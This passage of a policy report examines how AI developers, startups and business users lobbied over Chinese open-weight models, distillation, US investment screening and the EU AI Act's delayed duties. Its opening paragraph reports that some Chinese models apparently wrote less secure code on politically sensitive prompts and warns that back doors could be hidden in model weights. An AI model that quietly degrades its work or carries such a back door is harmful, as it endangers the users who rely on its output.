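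Business users face some risks themselves. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Cotton warned that developers could hide back doors in the weights and that audits might miss them. Running a model on American servers keeps customers' data away from the developer but does not make the code the model writes any safer.

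### The dispute over distillation

American developers had complained about distillation well before K3. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. OpenAI told lawmakers that China was "appropriating and repackaging American innovation" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously supported a bill to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models and punish them, including with sanctions.

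On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to make K3 and of training K3 on banned Nvidia servers. Several researchers doubted the distillation charge because Fable 5 had been available for only three days in June and then from 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, said that distillation alone could not produce a model like K3 in that time, according to 华侨网's *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026).

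Given the dates, K3 is very unlikely to have been mainly a copy of Fable 5. Distillation could still have played a smaller role, because a developer can use another model's answers in the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

The accusation against the Chinese industry as a whole has stronger support. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

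Developers struggle to stop these campaigns on their own. The operators use many fake accounts, and although Anthropic closes the accounts it identifies, it often does so only after they have collected large amounts of data. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, compared finding unauthorised distillation among ordinary requests to searching for needles in "an enormous haystack". He thought developers could do better if they shared information.

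A ban on using Chinese models would not stop Chinese developers from collecting answers from American models. Sanctions would target the developers more directly, and could stop American companies from paying Moonshot for access. They might have less effect on companies like Airbnb and DoorDash, which run downloaded weights and pay the developers nothing.

### Would a ban hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI?

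Startups and some officials suspected that closed-model developers wanted a ban for commercial reasons. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". According to an Axios report cited by PPC Land, an unnamed source said that leading AI developers or their allies proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models.

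These reports can be consistent with Amodei's denial, because the "allies" may have acted without Anthropic and "curbs" could mean limits on chips and distillation. Amodei also conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

Anthropic's public opposition to a ban is better evidence of what it believes than its support for chip controls, because a closed-model developer should profit from a ban on cheap foreign competitors. But Anthropic risked little by opposing a ban. A White House official had already dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation", and many of the startups that objected were Anthropic's customers or potential customers.

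The three measures that Amodei did support could also help Anthropic. Fewer chips and less distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and testing could delay their models. The Next Web noted that if Moonshot had copied Fable, Anthropic had suffered a direct commercial injury. But mandatory tests would delay Anthropic's own models too. Private records of what its lobbyists asked for would be stronger evidence than any public statement.

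The charge that a ban would create a monopoly is also exaggerated, because American companies could still have chosen among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and any open-weight models the government allowed. But they would have lost their cheapest good options, and the remaining developers would have had less reason to cut prices. Anthropic would probably have gained some customers, though fewer than Doshi implied.

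### What the government did

No general ban had followed by the time the House chairmen reported in November. Officials had considered several restrictions over the previous year, according to the Axios report that PPC Land summarises. One draft executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, which would have put most of the cost on cloud companies. Officials who were worried about innovation had stopped all these efforts.

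The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes this as an effective ban on American access to their models. That seems doubtful for models that anyone can download, since Coinbase was openly using Zhipu's GLM models even though Zhipu was already on the list.

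The Defense Department had already barred its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek, and some other agencies had blocked it on their own systems. On 29 July Cotton asked Lutnick to extend the prohibition to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

In November, the House chairmen similarly recommended keeping Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, with a narrow process for exceptions. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations, including an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Moonshot's role in Composer 2.

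These proposals were close to what the Little Tech Association had accepted in July. Most of its members could probably accept them, since a young startup with no government customers would lose little. The exact wording matters more to a large contractor. If the rule covers only work done under a federal contract, Microsoft could still use DeepSeek in products for private customers. If it covers everything a contractor does, Microsoft would have to choose between DeepSeek and its government business.

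The chairmen also called for a national effort to build American open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees had examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Startups, chip sellers, and politicians who worry about China could all support an American alternative. Closed-model developers have the most to lose, because they could not ask the government to exclude an American competitor on national security grounds.

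### Cursor's new owner

Anysphere began as a business user that sold a coding tool built on other companies' models. It also became something like a developer when it adapted a Moonshot model into Composer 2. It then competed with Anthropic for programmers while benefiting from a Chinese model that Anthropic's supporters wanted to restrict.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has since bought Cursor. The price was $60 billion, according to Slashdot's summary of a CNBC report. The purchase gave Cursor less reason to defend Chinese models, because its new owner could supply an American one. A ban on Chinese models might help SpaceX if other coding tools lost their cheap models while Cursor switched to xAI's.

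SpaceX nevertheless signed the letter in favour of open weights, and Elon Musk gave Huang's post his "full support". The letter did not commit SpaceX to defending Chinese models, so the company could still favour limits on them later. Cotton's proposal would give SpaceX a practical reason to stop using Moonshot's model, because large defence contractors write software with Cursor.

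## Screening investment in Chinese and American AI

AI developers pay for chips and researchers largely with investors' money, and the US government restricts such investment both into and out of the country. Since January 2025, an outbound programme has barred Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies. Inbound screening, which is much older, covers foreigners who buy into American companies. Trade theory predicts that developers will dislike limits on their own funding and welcome limits on their competitors'.

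### Barred and notifiable deals

President Biden ordered the outbound investment programme in August 2023. The US Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) set out the rules, which cover Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Treasury reasoned that, besides money, American investors provide management advice, contacts and prestige, which might help a Chinese company develop military technology faster.

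Investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is barred, notifiable or unrestricted, since Treasury does not normally approve deals in advance. If a deal is notifiable, they may go ahead but must tell Treasury within 30 days of completing it. The rules cover private share purchases, joint ventures, some loans and new operations in China, but generally not publicly traded shares.

For AI, the category depends on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it. In October 2026 Treasury proposed replacing these distinctions with a flat ban.

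| What the Chinese company develops | Rule since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if mainly on biological sequence data | Barred | Barred |
| A smaller model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notifiable | Barred |
| A system exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Barred | Barred |
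| A system designed partly for those uses, or meant for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Notifiable | Barred |
| Other AI | Unrestricted | Barred |

Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^23 operations would take 100 chips about 29 days and cost roughly $140,000. Training one with 10^25 operations in the same time would take 10,000 chips and cost $14 million. The notification rule therefore applies to fairly small developers. Several commenters asked Treasury to ban only investments in companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, and one pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already been trained with 10^25.

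A company outside China can count as Chinese if Chinese citizens or companies own at least half of it. Chinese citizens who are also American citizens or permanent residents are exempt. An American startup could therefore be off limits to American investors because its founder is a Chinese student.

### The COINS Act

Congress put the programme into law on 18 December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, part of the same annual defence bill that left out the GAIN AI Act. Until then, the programme had rested on an executive order, which a president can revoke. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Act added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, with Venezuela included only while Nicolás Maduro governed it. The Act will lapse after seven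 years unless Congress renews it, according to Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026).

The Act changed little at first because the old rules stay in force until Treasury finishes new ones. Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* (2026) calls it good for financial services providers but largely the status quo for investors. Enforcement also looked underfunded. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) notes that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, but Treasury requested less than $10 million and seven new staff.

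The proposal of 22 October 2026 was much more ambitious. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI was advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. Its new definition of "super intelligence" systems covers anything that runs on a model, including agent software, robots and self-driving cars, and might even cover a program that recommends restaurants. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments in China* (2026) notes that the proposal also bars investment in much of Chinese biotechnology, a sector the Act does not name.

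The proposal would still leave out many financial investments. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would exclude stock purchases and apply only to investments above $50,000. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027.

### What investors and multinationals asked for

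Comment letters on the original programme show what each group wanted. Almost every group accepted the aim and argued about the scope.

The National Venture Capital Association (2023) complained mainly about the cost of compliance at home, which it called a regulatory tax. It said its members would have to check every startup they funded for Chinese owners and restricted technology, even in the "tens of thousands" of deals with no connection to Chinese national security.

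The cost of screening may be small for each deal but large relative to what screening achieves. The US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. If American investors spent $2,000 on checks for each of 10,000 deals a year, they would pay about $350,000 per notification. This calculation leaves out the barred deals that investors abandoned, and preventing such deals is the programme's main purpose.

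The association also wanted to exempt venture funds that took small stakes without a say in the company. Treasury had proposed such an exemption only for limited partners, which are the pension funds and other institutions that supply a fund's money. Venture capitalists feared that these institutions would prefer European or Chinese funds, which could invest in any AI company they liked. The limited partners' association, ILPA, asked for a clearer exemption.

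The venture capitalists' best argument was that restricting funding for Chinese founders in America would push talented people to build their companies elsewhere. They asked for an exemption for young startups. Treasury refused to exempt companies just because they were in the United States, saying such an exemption would create a loophole.

Private equity and venture capital firms in Hong Kong had a more direct stake. Their association, HKVCA (2023), said the draft would cover purely consumer businesses with no military or surveillance ties. Treasury's thresholds partly addressed that complaint, but the 2026 proposal would revive it.

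The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents chip firms, emphasised their business in China, which provided more than a third of American chip revenue. It objected that Treasury had widened the rules to cover expansions of existing operations and joint ventures. It also asked Washington to wait for its allies, since European and Asian competitors could otherwise take American companies' business. It cited a 92% rise in European investment in China in 2022. But that rise followed several years of decline and covered all industries, so it does not show that Europeans replaced American investors in chips or AI.

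The US-China Business Council, speaking for multinationals with Chinese affiliates, urged restraint in any expansion of screening and asked Congress and the administration for "one clear set of rules." This fits the Costa Rican survey, in which multinationals valued investment protection more than any other part of a trade policy.

AI developers' positions are harder to determine, because Treasury summarised the letters without naming their writers. American developers had a reason to want a strict programme, but they may not have cared much. American direct investment and venture capital deals in China had already fallen by nearly 52% between 2022 and 2023, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, so there was less investment left to block. Amodei's July 2026 list of measures against Chinese developers did not mention investment.

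### Sunk investments and the 2024 spending bill

In earlier trade disputes, American firms that had sunk money into Chinese production lobbied hardest to keep trade open. The letters only partly support that pattern. Chip firms and multinationals concentrated on their existing operations, while venture capitalists, who had less money tied up in factories, talked more about future deals. But the letters show only what each group wanted, so they can't be used to compare how hard the groups lobbied. The programme also applies mostly to new investment, so it threatens a company with a finished factory in China less than one that plans to expand.

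The best-known allegation about sunk investments concerns Tesla. In December 2024, congressional leaders agreed on a spending bill that would have put outbound screening into law a year before the COINS Act. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, helped lead online opposition to the bill, and Congress passed a narrower one without the screening provision. In *Letter from RM DeLauro to Congressional Leadership* (2024), Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, blamed Musk for the provision's removal and alleged that he wanted to protect his Chinese interests.

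Tesla had a lot to protect in China. Its Shanghai plant made about half of its cars, according to a statement from DeLauro's office. Reuters, in a report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, said that DeLauro also cited a new $200 million battery factory in China and that some supporters of screening wanted it to cover large batteries.

This shows that Musk had a motive, but not that he acted on it. The bill contained hundreds of pages of other provisions, so someone could have opposed it without caring about investment in China. The threat to Tesla's new factory was also indirect, because batteries were only something that advocates wanted to add. NOTUS's *Republican China Hawks Say the Next Government Funding Bill Won’t Have China* reports that China provisions were about to be left out of the next spending bill too, partly because their own supporters thought it was the wrong place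 for them. A record of Musk or Tesla asking legislators to remove this provision would be better evidence.

Tesla may have more reason to object to the 2026 proposal. If a Chinese subsidiary started to develop self-driving software, the proposed definition of AI could extend the ban to new investment by its American parent.

### Firms that only use AI

The prediction that business users would stay out of investment disputes holds up fairly well. Treasury received 60 letters on its first outline and just over 40 on the full draft. It said the first 60 came mostly from business associations, along with individuals and companies in finance, law and technology.

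Some commenters asked Treasury to exempt medical and automotive robots, which suggests that industries using AI were paying attention. The commenters probably wrote because they or their clients invest in China, not because they buy AI. Treasury refused, saying it needed to see deals involving technology with both civilian and military uses.

Business users got one useful exemption. Adapting someone else's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use generally does not by itself bring a Chinese company under the rules. An American retailer can therefore invest in a Chinese chain that has tuned a model to answer its employees' questions. If the chain sold the tuned model to other shops, it would lose the exemption. A flat ban on AI investment makes the exemption far more valuable, so business users with Chinese affiliates have a reason to join this dispute even if other users do not.

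### Foreign money for American developers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, screens inbound investment. It can recommend that the president block a foreign purchase, or let the deal proceed on conditions. Its powers reach some minority stakes in sensitive technology companies, but generally only if the investor gets a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a say in important decisions. A foreign fund that seeks only a financial return can often avoid review.

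This suits AI developers, which have raised a lot of money from Gulf investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. Anthropic listed Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors in its $13 billion September 2025 round.

In May 2025 Treasury announced a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, which the law firm Proskauer traces to Trump's America First Investment Policy. That policy promises easier access to investors who can show they keep their distance from China. A Gulf fund might therefore have to choose between investing in Chinese AI companies and getting quick approval to invest in American ones. This benefits American developers by giving them more investors and possibly leaving their Chinese competitors with fewer.

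Suppose a developer worth $100 billion needs to raise $10 billion. It would sell new investors 9.1% of the enlarged company. If strict inbound rules kept out the Gulf funds and the remaining investors valued the developer at only $80 billion, it would have to sell 11.1%. If the $100 billion valuation was right, selling the extra two percentage points would cost the existing owners about $2.2 billion.

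The developer would spend much of any foreign investment on chips. Limits on chip exports may leave more for it to buy during a shortage, and lenient rules on inbound investment help it pay for them, so it can favour both without contradiction.

The two positions are harder to combine when the investor's own government wants chips. Anthropic supported the 2025 diffusion rule, which would have capped chip shipments to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A few months later, Wired published a message in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek Gulf money. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier without it would be much harder, although accepting it would probably enrich dictators. He distinguished purely financial investment from letting those governments control the supply of AI.

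That distinction is reasonable if the investor has no influence. But a developer that expects to need another $10 billion next year may hesitate to annoy the investors who provided the last $10 billion, even if none of them sits on its board. Such a company can more easily support export rules aimed only at China than global limits that also affect its investors.

### Manus between Washington and Beijing

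The startup Butterfly Effect shows how hard it is to tell which companies these rules cover. It was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Within two months, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that Treasury was reviewing a $75 million investment in the company led by Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm.

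The outbound programme covers purchases of shares in private companies, and Manus's offices in Beijing and Wuhan suggest that it counted as Chinese under the programme. It is less clear whether its work was restricted. According to scriptxeno, a blog that relays Semafor's reporting, Benchmark's lawyers approved the deal because Manus was not legally based in China and because it built on other companies' models. Benchmark was in effect arguing that Manus was a business user of AI rather than a developer.

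The rules give some support to both sides. They count software that runs on a model as an AI system, but restrict it only if it has a listed use or passes a computing threshold. If Treasury counted the computation used to train the models Manus relied on, the deal might have required notification or even been barred. If it counted only Manus's own computation, the total could have been well under 10^23 operations. The exemption for adapting other companies' models would not have covered Manus, because it sold its product.

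Benchmark would lose the argument under the 2026 proposal, which would cover agent software regardless of the computation behind it. The proposal would also cover companies that Chinese citizens direct or that do most of their business in China, wherever they are officially headquartered. Rhodium Group thinks Treasury probably wrote these provisions to prevent another case like Manus, after struggling to justify its review.

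By then the company had moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times the earlier $500 million valuation reported in China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Treasury's 2024 draft rules had exempted deals that buy out Chinese owners, and that exemption may have covered Meta's purchase. CFIUS had no obvious role, since no foreigner was buying into an American company.

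The Chinese government stopped the deal instead. It opened an investigation soon after the announcement and ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026).

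Moving to Singapore had therefore not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, and Treasury's proposal would also make such a move less useful in Washington. Had Manus moved to California instead, Treasury could still have treated it as Chinese if founders without American residency kept half the shares, and CFIUS could have reviewed new Chinese investors. The company might have had trouble raising money from either country.

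The dispute also affected Manus's customers. In August the company told some users to save their work by the 23rd, because it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) says Manus blamed regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming them. A business user may have no reason to lobby on investment screening until its supplier is sold, when it is too late to influence the rules.

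By September Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and China Money Network mentioned talks that could make Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, its biggest shareholder.

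## The EU AI Act: business users and model developers

Business users stayed out of most disputes over chips and investment because other firms bore the cost of the controls. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on both business users and the developers whose models they buy, so each side can gain if the other has to do more. In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the duties on users and on the firms that build products for them, but left the duties on model developers in place.

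### Who has to do what

The Act regulates AI models separately from the systems built on them. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), written for businesses by the law firm CMS, gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot, a system that runs on it. The duties for a model depend mainly on how capable it is, while those for a system depend on its purpose. The strictest system duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or controlling safety functions in a medical device.

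If a software company builds a credit-scoring tool on a Mistral model and sells it to a bank, the amended Act divides the legal obligations among Mistral, the software company and the bank. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Act with the changes marked.

| Role | Firm | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Mistral | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
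| Provider of a high-risk system | Software company | Manage risks, check the data, test accuracy, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before selling the tool |
| Deployer | Bank | Follow the instructions, have trained staff oversee the tool, keep its logs and assess its effects on people's rights |

Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure their models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure above which the US Treasury bars American investment in Chinese developers.

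Mistral must tell the software company what the model is designed to do, how to integrate it, what its licence and usage policy allow, and what kinds of data went into it. The information must be good enough for the software company to understand the model's limits and meet its own duties. This rule doesn't require Mistral to tell the bank anything, so the bank depends on the software company's instructions. A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence is exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model is one of the most advanced.

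A firm's role can also change. A bank that uses Copilot to draft emails is a deployer with few duties. If it adapts Copilot to score borrowers, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the software company's duties as well as its own.

### Why users prefer duties on developers

Suppose 1,000 software companies build on the same model, and each needs to know how often its output contains made-up facts. If the developer tests this once for €2 million and passes on the whole cost, each customer pays €2,000. If each customer runs its own tests for €50,000, they spend €50 million in total, mostly on repeating one another's work.

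While the EU was negotiating the Act, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, argued that customers cannot do some of the compliance work themselves. The alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* points out that a small firm using a model over the internet cannot inspect the model's training data or confirm how the developer managed risks. The alliance accused large technology companies of trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act and asked for developers to carry "a fair share of the burden". More than 50 small firms signed an open letter with similar proposals.

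These firms asked for stricter duties on their own suppliers, the model developers, because they expected to have to meet those duties themselves if the developers did not. Business users rarely made such requests in the disputes over chips and Chinese models.

Duties on system providers can heavily burden a small company. The German AI Association's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that had spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product. A small legal technology firm counted about a thousand pages of relevant rules. Both firms had a reason to exaggerate, but fixed costs are harder for small firms to bear.

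Business users still don't benefit from every duty placed on developers. Mistral can measure how often its model invents facts, but it cannot easily check whether a lending tool that another company builds on the model will reject too many women. If Mistral had to check every possible use, it might raise its prices or release its models later in Europe. An airline that uses AI only to draft replies to customers has no high-risk duties to shift to the developer, so it would gain little in return for any higher prices or delays.

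The firm with the legal duty may not be the one that pays for compliance, either. The German AI Association complained that large deployers were free to use contracts to push compliance work onto small providers, even when the deployer controlled how the system worked in practice. The software company could therefore be caught between a developer that explains too little and a bank that demands guarantees.

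### The "stop the clock" letter

On 3 July 2025 the heads of 46 European companies and associations asked the European Commission to suspend the Act's main duties for two years, according to heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, published the letter and now lists 58 signatories.

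| Type of signatory | Approximate number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, internet and specialised AI companies | 30 | Celonis, Personio, ElevenLabs |
| Manufacturers, banks, retailers, airlines and other established businesses, with a few startups | 20 | Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, BNP Paribas, Carrefour |
| Developers of general-purpose models | 2 | Mistral, Black Forest Labs |
| Associations and the organiser | 6 | German AI Association, Dutch Startup Association |

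The signatories wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the rules for general-purpose models, due a month after the letter. They also wanted the EU to simplify both sets of rules during the pause. They complained that the Commission had not yet published the guidance that companies needed, including a code of practice for model developers.

Business users opposed both their own duties and those on developers. Trade theory suggested that they would tolerate the duties on developers, and the documentation that developers had to provide would have helped many of them. Some may have feared that developers would hold back new models from Europe. Others, such as firms that heavily modify a model, could have become model providers themselves. Possibly, business users cared mainly about the high-risk rules and opposed the developer rules to keep Mistral in the coalition,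 since they lost nothing by doing so.

Business users objected earlier than American computer makers did in the 1980s. More than 150 European executives objected to the draft Act in 2023, and the 2025 letter came a year before the high-risk rules were due. The Act told companies years in advance what they would have to do, whereas buyers learn how much a price floor will cost them only when prices rise. General Catalyst may also have helped to organise the signatories, as investors such as Y Combinator may have done for American startups.

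The Commission rejected the request the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

### Which developers signed the code of practice

The European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, as the Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model.

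Signing the EU code of practice offered developers more legal certainty and less paperwork. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The European Commission now lists 21 that accept the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral.

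Anthropic said the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reflected principles it already supported. Google signed the code but warned that it and the AI Act could slow AI development in Europe. Both companies already had their own safety policies, so complying with the code's safety chapter probably required less new work from them than it would from a developer without such policies.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

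Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He cited the European companies' letter in support, although they had written it before the code came out. Meta's refusal fits the prediction that open-weight developers will resist duties to monitor models they have already released. But Mistral also publishes open-weight models and signed, so Meta's release method cannot fully explain its refusal.

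Mistral asked for a two-year pause, then signed the code within a month. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, also signed both the request and the code. Signing both was consistent with their interests, because a developer may prefer a delay but choose the cheapest way to comply if it doesn't get one.

### What the EU delayed and what it kept

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after ruling out a pause, the European Commission proposed pausing the high-risk rules. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have started the rules some months after the Commission decided that technical standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The German AI Association asked for fixed dates, arguing that companies could not plan without knowing when the Commission would decide.

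Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). Parliament and the national governments had hoped to agree by the end of April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over AI in products that already have their own safety laws delayed them. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

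| Duty | Who carries it | What businesses asked for | Law in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | System providers and deployers | Two-year pause | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Mainly manufacturers | Two-year pause | Delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028; machinery moves to its own safety law |
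| Duties for general-purpose models | Developers | Two-year pause | No delay |
| AI training for staff | Providers and deployers | A clearer, lighter duty | Firms must support training but need not guarantee a level of knowledge |
| Registration of systems that narrowly avoid the high-risk category | System providers | Abolition | Kept, with a shorter form |
| Help for firms that turn an existing system into a high-risk one | Original provider of the system | More help from suppliers | More detailed, with fines, but delayed with the high-risk rules |

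Business users gained most from the delay. Banks welcomed it, although from August 2026 they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The European AI Forum, which had signed the 2025 letter, said the proposed delay met a long-standing demand from startups.

Some systems will be exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. A company that sells a hiring tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting those duties, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 must comply from the start. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, which may happen quickly with AI products. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

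An exception also weakens the new help for downstream firms. The original provider must share technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could presumably put this in its terms of use, and a small customer would have little power to get it removed.

Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the model's supplier, covering the information and access the provider needs. The exemption for open-source suppliers does not cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the provision would require a company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded Kimi model to have an agreement with Moonshot, which may have no reason to sign one.

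The amendment also treats vertically integrated companies differently. The Commission's AI Office will supervise most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as Google's Gemini app. A startup that builds on another company's model will usually deal with national authorities instead. Having a single regulator should simplify compliance for Google, but the oversight may be no less demanding, since the AI Office also has the most expertise in Google's models.

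### Did business support decide which duties survived?

The EU's rules only partly matched what businesses wanted. Small firms supported the supply-chain duties, which became more detailed. The training duty survived in a weaker form, close to what the German AI Association wanted. But registration survived although the association called it pointless, and the EU also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

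The duties on model developers are the most important exception, because 58 signatories had asked to pause them. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, also asked in 2026 for a delay, until at least August 2028. By 2026 the duties had been in force for months, and most of the large developers had signed the code. A developer that has already paid to comply gains less from a delay, and may not want to help a competitor that has not. Most of these developers are also American, so European politicians had few domestic companies to protect apart from Mistral.

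The availability of technical guidance may matter more than any of this. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) notes that Europe's standards bodies missed April and August 2025 deadlines for the standards that support the high-risk rules. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what officials would accept. Model developers had the code of practice, although following it does not give them the presumption of compliance that an official standard would. The missing standards gave businesses a good argument for delaying the high-risk rules that was harder to make about model developers' duties.

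### American pressure and the fear of falling behind

The EU might also have delayed the rules to please Washington. Bertuzzi reported that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The US Chamber of Commerce had backed a pause in June 2025, when Poland was about to propose one to the other national governments (Helzer and Torres, 2025). This was almost a month before the European executives' letter, so the letter added to an existing campaign.

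However, the duties of OpenAI, Google and Meta as model developers started on time in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. If American pressure had determined the result, these companies should have been among the main winners. American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe did benefit from the delay, and private pressure could have influenced its length. Still, the result fits what European business users wanted better than it fits the American government's public complaints.

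Europe's fear of falling behind explains more. The 2025 letter cited warnings about European competitiveness from Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and the EU defended the 2026 changes in similar terms. Europe has few frontier developers but many manufacturers and banks that could use AI, so a government worried about competitiveness would try to make AI easier to adopt. The influence of this fear is hard to separate from that of business lobbying, because the companies asking for relief also warned that Europe would fall behind.

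The delay may not satisfy business users for long. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. The high-risk duties are largely intact, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published just one of the standards that companies were waiting for. If the others are still missing in late 2027, business users will have the same argument for another delay.

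## American safety laws for frontier developers

The safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since 2025 put nearly all their duties on a few large developers, unlike the EU AI Act. Business users therefore had little reason to fight them, and most stayed silent. However, some startups far too small for these laws to cover campaigned against the early bills. Anthropic, which would have to comply, supported California's law.

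### From SB 1047 to SB 53

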